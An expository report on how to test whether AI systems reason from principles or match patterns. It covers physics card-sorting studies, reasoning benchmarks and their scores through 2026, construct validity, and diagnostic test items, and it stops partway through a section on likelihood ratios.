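# Benchmarks for assessing principle-based reasoning in AI systems

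## What does it mean to reason from a principle rather than match patterns?

Principle-based reasoning means reaching an answer by choosing a principle (a general rule or law) and applying it to the features of a case that the principle makes relevant. Pattern matching means reaching an answer from its resemblance to earlier examples, without using the principle that makes the answer correct. One pupil might work out 7 × 12 by adding 7 × 10 and 7 × 2, while another remembers that it is 84. A teacher who sees only the answer cannot tell which method a pupil used. Researchers who test AI systems have the same problem on a larger scale, because these systems have learned from far more worked examples than any pupil.

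Most of those systems are language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by making these predictions repeatedly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Many models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. The score is usually the share of final answers that are correct.

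### How experts and novices sort physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) studied this contrast experimentally in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. They typed 24 problems from a mechanics textbook on separate cards. The experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each sorted the cards into groups by similarity of solution, without pencil and paper so that nobody could solve the problems first. Each then sorted the cards again and explained the groups.

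Experts and novices made about the same number of groups (8.4 and 8.6 on average), and both largely repeated their own sorting on the second try. They differed in which problems they grouped together. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven of the eight paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. The problems that experts paired were not alike in their objects, wording or equations. Six of the eight experts paired two problems that can be solved with the conservation of energy, and six paired two that can be solved with Newton's second law.

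A follow-up used 20 problems that varied the objects in the story (springs, pulleys, inclined planes) separately from the law that gives the solution. One novice sorted them by object. He also labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because their stories mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. He was relying on a surface feature, such as a name, wording or notation, which can change without changing the correct answer. A physics professor's grouping matched the researchers' analysis on all but one problem.

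In another study, two physicists and two novices thought aloud about how they would approach each problem. In one problem, a block of mass *M* falls from a height *X* onto a spring, and the solver has to find the spring's maximum compression. One physicist chose conservation of energy and proposed equating the block's potential energy at the top with the spring's energy at the bottom. One novice connected falling with gravity (*F* = *Mg*) and the spring with the spring equation (*F* = −*kx*, where *k* is the spring's stiffness and *x* its compression), and set the two forces equal.

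If the height *X* is measured from the top of the spring, the physicist's approach gives *Mg*(*X* + *x*) = ½*kx*². The novice's approach gives *x* = *Mg*/*k*, which describes a block at rest on the spring. Because this formula doesn't include the height, it gives the same compression for a fall of one centimetre as for a fall of ten metres.

The spring problem also shows that principle-based reasoning has three parts:

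- **Selecting** a principle: deciding that conservation of energy, and not a balance of forces, settles the question.
- **Mapping** it onto the case: deciding which moments count as "before" and "after", which forms of energy are present at each, and whether friction matters.
- **Deriving** the answer: solving the resulting equation for *x*.

Each part can fail on its own. A solver who chooses conservation of energy but forgets that the block keeps falling as the spring compresses will write *MgX* = ½*kx*², which is the right principle with a faulty mapping. Another may set up the right equation and then make an algebra mistake. In *Choosing the right solution approach*, Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2011) raise a similar possibility, that novice students know the types of problem perfectly well but cannot match a given problem to a type.

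Mapping is hard because problem texts seldom state the features that matter. The physicists in the 1981 study cited features they had to infer, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces. Chi and colleagues call these second-order features, and the novices almost never mentioned them. The three parts also don't come in a strict order. One physicist named her first candidate principle after reading, on average, about a fifth of a problem, and used the rest to check it.

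The 1981 study was small, and its sharp divide between experts and novices has been hard to reproduce. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) review the attempts in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*. Veldhuis tested 94 introductory students and 20 professors, and could draw no conclusion from ordinary textbook problems or from a set modelled on the original. The divide appeared only in sets where every problem combined exactly one surface feature with exactly one law, and even there the novices did not simply sort by surface feature. In their own experiment, with 18 professors and 23 students, Wolf and colleagues found that expertise explained less of the variation than a general sorting habit unrelated to expertise. The 1981 study is therefore more useful for explaining the distinction than for describing how students in general behave.

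One of the three, Kortemeyer, later gave the original sorting instruction to GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's reasoning model, with 60 questions from two of his own final exams (*The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, 2025). The model grouped them under headings such as "Momentum & collisions" and "Optics", and he judged the outcome "not novice-like". This was a single informal trial. The headings also resemble textbook chapter titles, and the optics group put polarisation together with lenses, although the two call for different laws. At most, the result bears on selecting a principle, since the trial did not test mapping or deriving.

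### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

The more recent *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can arrive at a correct answer and illustrates each with an item from an existing benchmark.

*Memorisation* is the near-exact retrieval of text from the model's training data. One example is naming the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. Someone who had never come across the term "appeal to ignorance" could not work out the answer.

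*Comprehension*, in their unusual sense of the word, is an association between words or facts that still holds when the text is reworded. For example, in one question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right answer.

*Reasoning* covers the cases where neither of these is enough. Their example describes a special education programme that improved the later schooling of the children studied, and concludes that a similar programme would help all children. The test-taker must find the option that exposes the flaw, which is that the investigators had unknowingly included many children who had already received some other education.

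Nwadike and colleagues define this last regime as search. The solver starts from the problem *x* and moves through intermediate states, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, until a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) shows that it has reached the goal. Both the choice of the next step and when to stop must depend on what the solver has found so far, so a fixed recipe of five steps does not qualify, however long the steps are. On this view, a chain of thought matters because a single pass through a language model allows only a fixed amount of sequential computation, whereas written steps can continue for as long as the problem needs. This view also leads them to recommend grading the steps as well as the answer.

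The regimes describe how a particular model handles an item, so the same item can fall under different regimes for different models. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to search for the solution to the fourth, they suggest, while a model that has seen ten thousand may complete the next one by habit.

Search and reasoning from a principle overlap, but neither implies the other. A physics problem in *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Identical resistors connect neighbouring points on a five-by-five grid. One corner is at voltage 0, the opposite corner is at *V*, and a third corner is at *V*/2. The task is to find which of several other points are also at *V*/2.

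A physicist can answer in one step. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the third corner swaps the 0 corner with the *V* corner and turns every voltage *v* into *V* − *v*. A point on that diagonal stays where it is, so *v* = *V* − *v*, and its voltage is *V*/2. Writing an equation for the current at every free point and solving for the 22 unknown voltages gives the same answer.

The one-step solution selects a principle (symmetry), maps it onto the circuit and derives the result, yet it involves hardly any search. Conversely, a program could search through thousands of intermediate states by trial and error and never use the symmetry. Xu and colleagues reserve the term "principle-based" for the short route. That seems a little too narrow, since the equations for the currents come from Kirchhoff's laws, which are principles too. The two routes differ in which principle they use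 and how much work it saves.

Nwadike and colleagues also count grokking as comprehension. In grokking, a network learns its training examples first and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Even if such a network has acquired a rule that holds for every new case, it does not reason if reasoning is defined by search. Under a definition by principle, whether it reasons depends on how far the rule extends.

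### Performance and competence

All of these distinctions concern what produces an answer, but a score records only the answer itself. Cognitive science describes this gap with two terms introduced by the linguist Noam Chomsky, competence and performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains competence as what a system knows, and performance as what it does when something prompts it to use that knowledge. For example, English speakers lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because their working memory runs out, even though they know the grammar.

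Psychologists have used the distinction to correct mistakes about other minds. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew. In other cases, the failure remains after the obvious obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made the case for a real lack of competence much stronger.

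In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) distinguish an AI system's performance, which is its test score, from its competence, which is the general ability the test should reveal. They gave three reasoning models grid puzzles and asked for the rule behind each answer. Judged by these rules, the models seemed worse at the intended kind of abstraction than their accuracy suggested when the puzzles were text, and better when the puzzles were images. A benchmark score can therefore overstate or understate competence, and a low score may reflect trouble reading the grid or formatting the reply.

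Evaluators risk excusing every failure as a mere limit on performance. Nim's case suggests they can avoid this by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. For example, a model that picks the right law but makes mistakes in long arithmetic should succeed once it has a calculator. If it still fails, arithmetic was not the obstacle, or not the only one.

### Is the contrast a false one?

Some researchers doubt that reasoning from principles and matching patterns are different things. Part of the case comes from the study of experts. Chi and colleagues rewrote what physicists in their study said about inclined planes as rules of the form "if the plane is smooth, use conservation of mechanical energy". Using such a rule requires recognising that its condition holds. They also compared the physicist's skill with that of the chess master, who remembers a large store of board positions.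 If expertise consists of this, experts also match patterns, but more abstract ones.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that humans and language models both answer everyday questions about cause and effect by matching patterns, and that this is reasonable because replacing the specifics of a situation with an abstract model is seldom useful in ordinary life. The paper suggests that the better models improved because their abstractions fit the task, not because their representations are more abstract overall, though it concedes that nobody could inspect the models' internal workings. If people reason this way, a test that marks models down for it holds them to a standard that people do not meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for this bias of judging machines against an inflated picture of human competence.

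Psychologists argued over rules and similarity for decades before language models appeared. In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater argued that the core of the distinction is how the mind matches stored information to a new item. On one natural reading, a rule's condition either holds or does not, whereas similarity comes in degrees. Tenenbaum treated both as special cases of a single process of Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs many possible rules by their probability given the examples. If the examples are 3, 9, 27 and 81, "powers of three" gets nearly all the weight, and the learner accepts 243 and rejects 80, as if following a rule. If they are 17, 18, 23 and 25, no single rule stands out, so the learner averages over many and finds numbers more acceptable the closer they are to the examples. Tenenbaum still thought the distinction might be useful for describing how a mind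 approximates this ideal.

I think the objection defeats a strict division into two kinds of process but weakens the case for testing much less. The novice with the spring was also following a rule, roughly "when there is a spring, write down *F* = −*kx* and balance it against the other force", which works for a block at rest but fails for a block that falls. The physicist's rule works for springs, ramps and pulleys, and it includes a condition for when it applies (no energy lost to friction). So one can ask how general a system's rule is and which cases it holds for, rather than whether the system uses rules or patterns. Pure memorisation is then the extreme case, a rule that covers only one item.

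The evidence about everyday life is also limited in scope. When people guess why a neighbour is late, perhaps no principle determines the answer, and resemblance to past cases may be the best guide. In arithmetic, mechanics or the application of a statute, a principle does determine the answer, and resemblance is reliable only to the extent that it leads to the same one.

### A working definition for testers

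A tester can put this into practice without settling what goes on inside the system. For a given principle and a given range of cases, a system reasons from the principle to the extent that:

1. its answers follow the features that the principle makes relevant;
2. its answers stay the same when other features change;
3. its answers change in the right way when the principle itself changes.

An exam question that Kortemeyer put to GPT-5 Thinking illustrates the first two conditions. A 60 kg woman stands on a scale in a lift that accelerates upwards under a known cable tension, and the scale reads 645 newtons. Moving the lift to the Moon with the same tension leaves the reading unchanged, because gravity cancels out of the equations. Replacing the woman with a 12 kg toddler lowers the reading to 137 newtons. Many students assume it would be 129, a fifth of 645, but the lift now has less mass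 to carry and accelerates faster. The model got all of this right. However, Kortemeyer had published the question about ten years earlier, so it may have been in the model's training data, and a correct answer to a well-known problem is weak evidence for either explanation.

The third condition requires a change in the law. Suppose the spring in the falling-block problem pushes back with a force of *kx*³ instead of *kx*. Its stored energy is then ¼*kx*⁴. A solver who works from conservation of energy will use that expression, while one who has only learned what such solutions usually look like will still write ½*kx*².

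These three conditions describe behaviour, and meeting them is evidence that a system uses the principle, not a definition of using it. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, drew a similar distinction when she criticised a proposal that, in her view, defined a rule by the consequences of using it. The evidence is strongest on items where the principle and a likely substitute give different answers. It covers only the cases tested, since a narrower rule can agree with the principle on every test item and still give a different answer on a new one.

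## What do existing reasoning and generalisation benchmarks measure?

The three conditions above concern how answers change when a case or a principle changes. Most benchmarks contain only one version of each item, so neither the case nor the principle changes. What we can infer about a model's method from a high score therefore depends on the items and how far they differ from what the model has already seen.

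### Knowledge examinations

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, 2020) contains four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from professional law to school physics. One physics question is about a ball that accelerates downwards at 9.8 m/s² when dropped. The test-taker has to choose the ball's acceleration just after release if someone throws it downwards instead, with no air resistance. The options are 9.8 m/s², more, less, and that it depends on the speed of the throw.

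The intended reasoning is that once the ball has left the hand, gravity is the only force on it, so the acceleration is still 9.8 m/s². But someone who has seen the question in a textbook can remember the answer, and someone with exam experience may notice that only one option gives an exact figure. Choosing an option for that reason is a shortcut that would fail on other questions that the same law covers. Guessing also raises scores, since a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest blindly scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. A score of 70% therefore corresponds to knowing 60%.

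Later examinations contain questions that are harder to look up. GPQA (2023) consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its designers tested them on skilled non-experts with web access to make sure that most of them failed. Humanity's Last Exam (2025) collects 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. Answering one of its published sample questions requires knowing how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The question is very hard because it requires specialised knowledge of anatomy. The number can't be derived from a general principle, and a model that has read the right monograph can give it without reasoning.

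### Mathematics

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of school word problems. In one of them, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the remainder at $2 each. The solver has to work out her daily income, which is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. A solver can get this right either by modelling the situation or by having learned that "remainder" usually means subtraction and "each" usually means multiplication.

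MATH (2021) and the AIME, an American school competition, require more advanced techniques. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, requires the most advanced. Its problems are unpublished and come in four tiers, the fourth at research level. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, and the prompt specifies the type of answer required, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

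Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes runs in which models could search the web and execute code. With these tools, a model could in principle compute some small cases, spot a formula and submit its value without proving anything.

### Logic puzzles and verbal logic

The questions in LogiQA (2020) come from China's civil service examination. Like the question about the special education programme in the previous section, each has a short passage containing an argument, and the test-taker picks the option that follows from it, weakens it or exposes its flaw. Because the passages deal with everyday matters, a model can sometimes choose the most plausible option without following the argument.

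ZebraLogic (2025) removes this help by generating puzzles whose facts are arbitrary. A small puzzle of this type has three houses in a row, three owners (Ann, Ben and Cara) and three drinks (tea, milk and coffee). Ben lives in the middle house. The tea drinker lives immediately to his left. Ann drinks coffee, so she cannot live in the first house and must live in the third. Cara therefore lives in the first house and drinks tea, which leaves Ben with milk.

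A grid with *N* houses and *M* attributes has (*N*!)^*M* possible arrangements. There are 36 here, but about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses and six attributes, so guessing is very unlikely to work on the larger grids. A solver can still succeed by mechanical trial and error, or by giving the clues to a constraint-solving program. Both methods follow the rules of the puzzle, but neither involves selecting a principle, since every clue is given and all of them apply.

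Newer logic tests vary the format. In TruthQuest, for instance, each speaker either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out which speakers lie.

### Compositional generalisation

In the last family of benchmarks, designers directly control what is new to the model in the test. SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, is a small artificial language of commands such as "walk twice" and "run left". The model translates each command into a sequence of actions. In one version, the training examples include "jump" only on its own, but they include other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice" → WALK WALK. The test commands combine "jump" with the rest of the language.

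Anyone who understands "twice" will translate "jump twice" as JUMP JUMP. The neural networks of the time translated nearly all the test commands correctly when these were a random sample, but almost none when they used "jump" in new combinations.

COGS (2020) tests whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar English words and structures. The model turns sentences into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. For example, the training data may contain "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, while the test uses it as the object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog."

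| Benchmark | What the scorer checks | What is new in the test items | Other ways to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choice among four options | New questions in familiar exam formats | Recalling the question; eliminating odd options |
| GPQA | Choice among four options | Expert questions that are hard to find online | Specialist recall; elimination |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Short answer or choice | Specialist questions, some about obscure facts | Recalling the fact |
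| GSM8K | Final number | New stories with a few arithmetic steps | Familiar templates; cue words |
| MATH, AIME | Final answer (0 to 999 in AIME) | New competition problems | Recalling a published solution; trying small cases |
| FrontierMath | Final answer, by program | Unpublished problems, up to research level | Conjecturing the answer from computed cases |
| LogiQA | Choice among four options | New passages, recurring types of argument | Picking the most plausible option |
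| ZebraLogic | Completed grid | Freshly generated puzzles, up to large grids | Exhaustive trial; an external solver |
| SCAN | Whole action sequence | New combinations; longer commands | Earlier exposure to the test; a fix that suits only this language |
| COGS | Whole logical formula | Words in new roles; deeper nesting | The same as for SCAN |

### Kinds of generalisation

These kinds of novelty differ a great deal in what they require. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) proposes the GenBench taxonomy for comparing them. The paper reviews 449 papers with 619 experiments and classifies each experiment by its motive, the type of generalisation, how the test data differ from the training data, the source of that difference, and the stage of model development at which it arises.

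The least demanding benchmarks test whether models can handle new examples of the same kind as their training data. For decades, researchers split one dataset at random, trained models on one part and tested them on the other. Scores on such tests rose quickly. On GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 less than a year later. Hupkes and colleagues cite many studies in which models with top scores on random splits still failed elsewhere, some because they relied on rules of thumb that happened to work on the split.

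The taxonomy distinguishes six types of generalisation. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of known parts, such as "jump twice", and structural generalisation means handling new grammatical forms. The other types are transfer to new tasks, new languages and new domains, and robustness, which is how stable a model's performance is when its training data contain misleading regularities.

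A principle should carry over to new combinations and to every domain it covers, while resemblance to earlier examples helps less as new cases differ more from them. Failures on longer problems are harder to interpret. A person who understands multiplication will still make mistakes when multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand, so a failure on a six-by-six grid may reflect poor bookkeeping (performance, in the earlier terms) rather than a missing rule.

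The data-shift axis comes closest to the working definition of principle-based reasoning. A *covariate shift* changes which items *x* occur, *p*(*x*), but not the relation between items and their correct answers *y*, *p*(*y*|*x*). SCAN's new combinations are an example. A *label shift* changes *p*(*y*|*x*), so the same item has a different correct answer. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9. Covariate shifts relate to the first two conditions of the working definition, and label shifts to the third. Of the benchmarks in the table, only some versions of SCAN and COGS were designed around a measured shift of either kind.

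A shift between training and test data is harder to establish for current language models because they are pretrained on large amounts of text. The 2018 networks were trained on SCAN from scratch, so the experimenters knew exactly which commands the training data contained. A current model's pretraining data contains "jump" and "twice" in countless English sentences, and probably descriptions of SCAN as well, so the split that made "jump twice" new in 2018 no longer does. Outsiders can seldom inspect this data, so the taxonomy includes a category for shifts that researchers only assume exist.

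### Scores in late 2026

AI systems reached high scores on the older examinations some time ago, leaving little room to measure further improvement. OpenAI reported 86% on MMLU for GPT-4 in 2023, and by the end of 2025 developers were reporting over 90% on the most widely used part of GPQA. Scores on GSM8K rose even faster. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the test when OpenAI introduced it, while OpenAI's system scored 55%. Two years later, the company's best model passed it easily.

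FrontierMath's hardest tier took about as long to saturate. In late 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of its 48 problems (13%) in a run on Epoch's usual set-up. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. In June, Anthropic's new model scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI claimed 98% for its latest model in *GPT-6 Astra*, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The last two scores come from a corrected version of the tier, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

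Some of this progress must come from newer models solving many problems that older models never solved, not just from more reliable work on problems already within reach. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs and found that the models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch guessed that those models would stay below 70% even with unlimited reruns. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers.

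Leading systems still score very differently on some tests. First Proof (2026) gave five systems ten research problems in October, allowed each 24 hours without human help, and had thirty experts grade the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine at more than fifty times the cost. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose developer publishes its parameters, solved none. The set-up can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software that managed its notes and earlier reasoning (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

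A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Scores this high still rule out some explanations of how the systems got their answers. If a shortcut gives the right answer on at most 60% of the items, a model that scores 98% must be doing something else on many of them. Blind guessing also cannot account for high scores on four-option questions.

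High scores could still come from a large collection of narrow methods that together cover the test. A model might have one technique for counting problems, another for certain equations and several hundred more, and choose among them by how a problem looks. It would score the same as a model with a few broad principles. Once both score near 100%, the benchmark also cannot show which would do better on harder or more unusual problems.

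### Evidence on construct validity

Saturation matters less if a benchmark never measured reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark designers address it. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189 and a language model to 522, from which 29 specialists kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. The specialists then coded how each benchmark's designers defined what they were measuring, chose items, scored answers and justified their claims.

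Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks reviewed. Across all subjects, 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Exact matching was used for at least part of the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

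Students sit the AIME mathematics exam without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score is therefore poor evidence that a model can carry out the same method with awkward numbers. GSM8K requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer does not show which of the three the model failed at. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more doubtful about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

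The review covers only articles up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the individual percentages are approximate.

#### Rating items by what they demand

Another approach is to rate each item by what it takes to solve it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for doing this. Eleven rate general abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and attention, and five rate knowledge of different fields. The other two rate how unusual an item is and how long it takes to complete, which make it harder for reasons unrelated to ability or knowledge.

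Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to a top category of 5 and above. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which the solver is told how five classes of things overlap and must work out how the first relates to the last. This puzzle might need level 4 in logical reasoning but level 0 in understanding other people's minds.

GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, applied the scales to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. Many benchmarks lacked specificity, sensitivity or both. The civil service questions meant to test logical reasoning also placed considerable demands on most of the other abilities. The reasoning section of LiveBench, which its designers meant to test only logical and spatial reasoning, had the same problem. Three tests of reasoning about time covered such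 a narrow range of difficulty that they could barely register improvement.

The researchers then ran 15 models on all the items. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, using only items where no other demand is higher. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 and an accuracy of 62%. Accuracy depends on the mix of items as well as on the model, so adding hundreds of copies of the test's hardest items would lower it to below 40%, while the ability would stay at 4.3.

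This dependence may explain some of the disagreement over whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the same research, a single model can score above 90% on some "reasoning" benchmarks and below 15% on others because the tests' demands differ so much.

The ratings also help predict which items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues measured this with a ranking score, which is how often a success received a higher predicted probability than a failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Microsoft advertises about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The corresponding figures in the 2025 preprint are ranking scores of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, which are different from the percentage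 of predictions that were right.

A more basic limitation for distinguishing principles from patterns is that the ratings describe the item, not how a model solved it. The scale for logical reasoning rates how far an item requires the solver to match rules to premises and apply them, which comes close to principle-based reasoning. But a model that has memorised the answer to a level-4 puzzle still gets full credit for solving it. The scale for unusual items is meant to catch such cases, but only by estimating how likely the item is to have appeared somewhere before.

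#### Do knowledge and reasoning tests rank models differently?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that "knowledge" and "reasoning" benchmarks measure different abilities. It compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them about capabilities and the rest about safety. If the abilities were different, some models should do well on one kind of benchmark and poorly on the other. But two benchmarks with different capability labels often ranked the models as similarly as two with the same label.

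They also tried to predict individual answers, first assuming that a model has one ability behind both benchmarks in a pair, and then assuming a separate ability for each. Assuming separate abilities improved the prediction by only 0.011 (on the same 0-to-1 ranking measure) when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Rankings were especially similar among benchmarks that use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers.

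These correlations do not prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same thing in a language model. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and scores on both kinds of test could rise together because larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this effect of general ability. Still, their results show that a model's high rank on a benchmark labelled "reasoning" is little evidence of an ability distinct from the one that knowledge tests measure.

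### The case for scoring answers alone

Accuracy is still a reasonable thing to measure. Hard, unpublished problems with checkable answers arguably leave little room for recall, and FrontierMath allows a partial test of that argument. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 items in the original Tier 4, while Epoch withholds the other 20. If knowledge of the solutions had driven the scores, OpenAI's models should have done worse on those 20.

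Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the hardest tier, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch had withheld (11 of 20) and 25% of the rest (7 of 28). On the easier tiers, it solved 42% of the withheld problems and 52% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. The numbers are small, but they don't support the suspicion that the model was repeating solutions it had seen.

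Open problems go a step further, because nobody has an answer that could leak. A model that correctly proves one cannot be recalling a published proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results on such problems from an internal model, along with versions of proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Scoring only the answer also avoids some measurement errors. Grading the reasoning usually requires experts, who are expensive, or an LLM judge, whose scoring tendencies can affect the result, as the clustering in Desai and colleagues' data suggests. And most users want correct answers. An engineer who needs the load on a beam may not care whether the model derived it from the laws of statics or recognised a familiar type of beam.

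The argument about recall is strong, but it covers only recall of answers. A solver can still solve a new problem with a familiar technique, chosen because the problem looks like earlier ones. Mathematicians do this too, and it is a reasonable method when the technique fits. It fails when a problem looks the same but needs a different approach, and a benchmark contains such problems only if someone deliberately includes them.

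Users may also need adequate citations and good exposition, which a program that only compares final answers doesn't check. In the First Proof trial, experts found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and gave a third of ProofCouncil's responses a negative average score for exposition.

The argument from users' needs also has a gap, because users need accuracy on their own cases. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on the AIME. Zhou and colleagues point out that this score does not help anyone predict whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even if that problem is known to be easy or very hard. Suppose an accountant tests a model on last year's tax returns and finds 98% of them correct. If her clients and the tax rules stay much the same, that figure may be all she needs. If Parliament changes a threshold in April, she cannot tell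 from that figure whether the model's answers will change accordingly.

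## How could a test tell a principle from a pattern?

The accountant in the last example had only last year's returns to test with, and on those, applying the tax law and copying last year's pattern give the same answers. To tell the two apart, she needs returns on which they give different answers. Such a return is a diagnostic item, which is a test item on which the intended principle leads to one answer and a rival strategy leads to another.

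A tester first lists the strategies a system could be using instead of the principle. She works out the answer each strategy would produce and looks for items where it differs from the principle's answer. Then she checks which of the two answers the system gives.

### A worked example: divisibility by 3

Suppose the task is to say whether a two-digit number is divisible by 3. The principle is to add the digits and check whether the sum is divisible by 3. It works because a number with tens digit *a* and units digit *b* equals 10*a* + *b* = 9*a* + (*a* + *b*), and 9*a* is divisible by 3. So 57 is divisible by 3 (5 + 7 = 12) and 46 is not (4 + 6 = 10).

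A pupil who remembers the sequence 3, 6, 9 might use a shortcut instead, and answer "yes" whenever the number ends in one of those digits. The 90 numbers from 10 to 99 divide as follows:

| | Ends in 3, 6 or 9 (shortcut gives "yes") | Ends in another digit (shortcut gives "no") |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 3 | 9 numbers, such as 36 | 21 numbers, such as 57 |
| Not divisible by 3 | 18 numbers, such as 46 | 42 numbers, such as 20 |

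The shortcut is right on 51 of the 90 numbers (57%), fewer than the 60 that answering "no" every time would get right. Yet it scores 100% on a test of 36, 63, 69, 96, 20, 41, 55 and 82. A teacher could easily write that test without noticing the problem, since the numbers look varied and half the answers are "yes".

The remaining 39 numbers are the diagnostic items, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for every one of them. It helps to score them separately, because a pupil who adds the digits but sometimes slips might get 90% on both groups, while a pupil who uses the shortcut gets 0% on the diagnostic items and 100% on the rest.

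Which items are diagnostic depends on the rival. If the rival is "always answer no", the diagnostic items are the 30 multiples of 3, including 36, which could not help rule out the first shortcut. If the rival is a memorised table of all 90 answers, no item below 100 is diagnostic, so the tester has to use longer numbers such as 127, which is not in the table. A pupil who looks up the last two digits instead will answer "yes", because 27 is a multiple of 3. The correct answer is "no", because 1 + 2 + 7 = 10, which is not a multiple of 3.

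### How much a correct answer counts

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of the observed answers if the system uses the principle, divided by their probability if it uses the rival.

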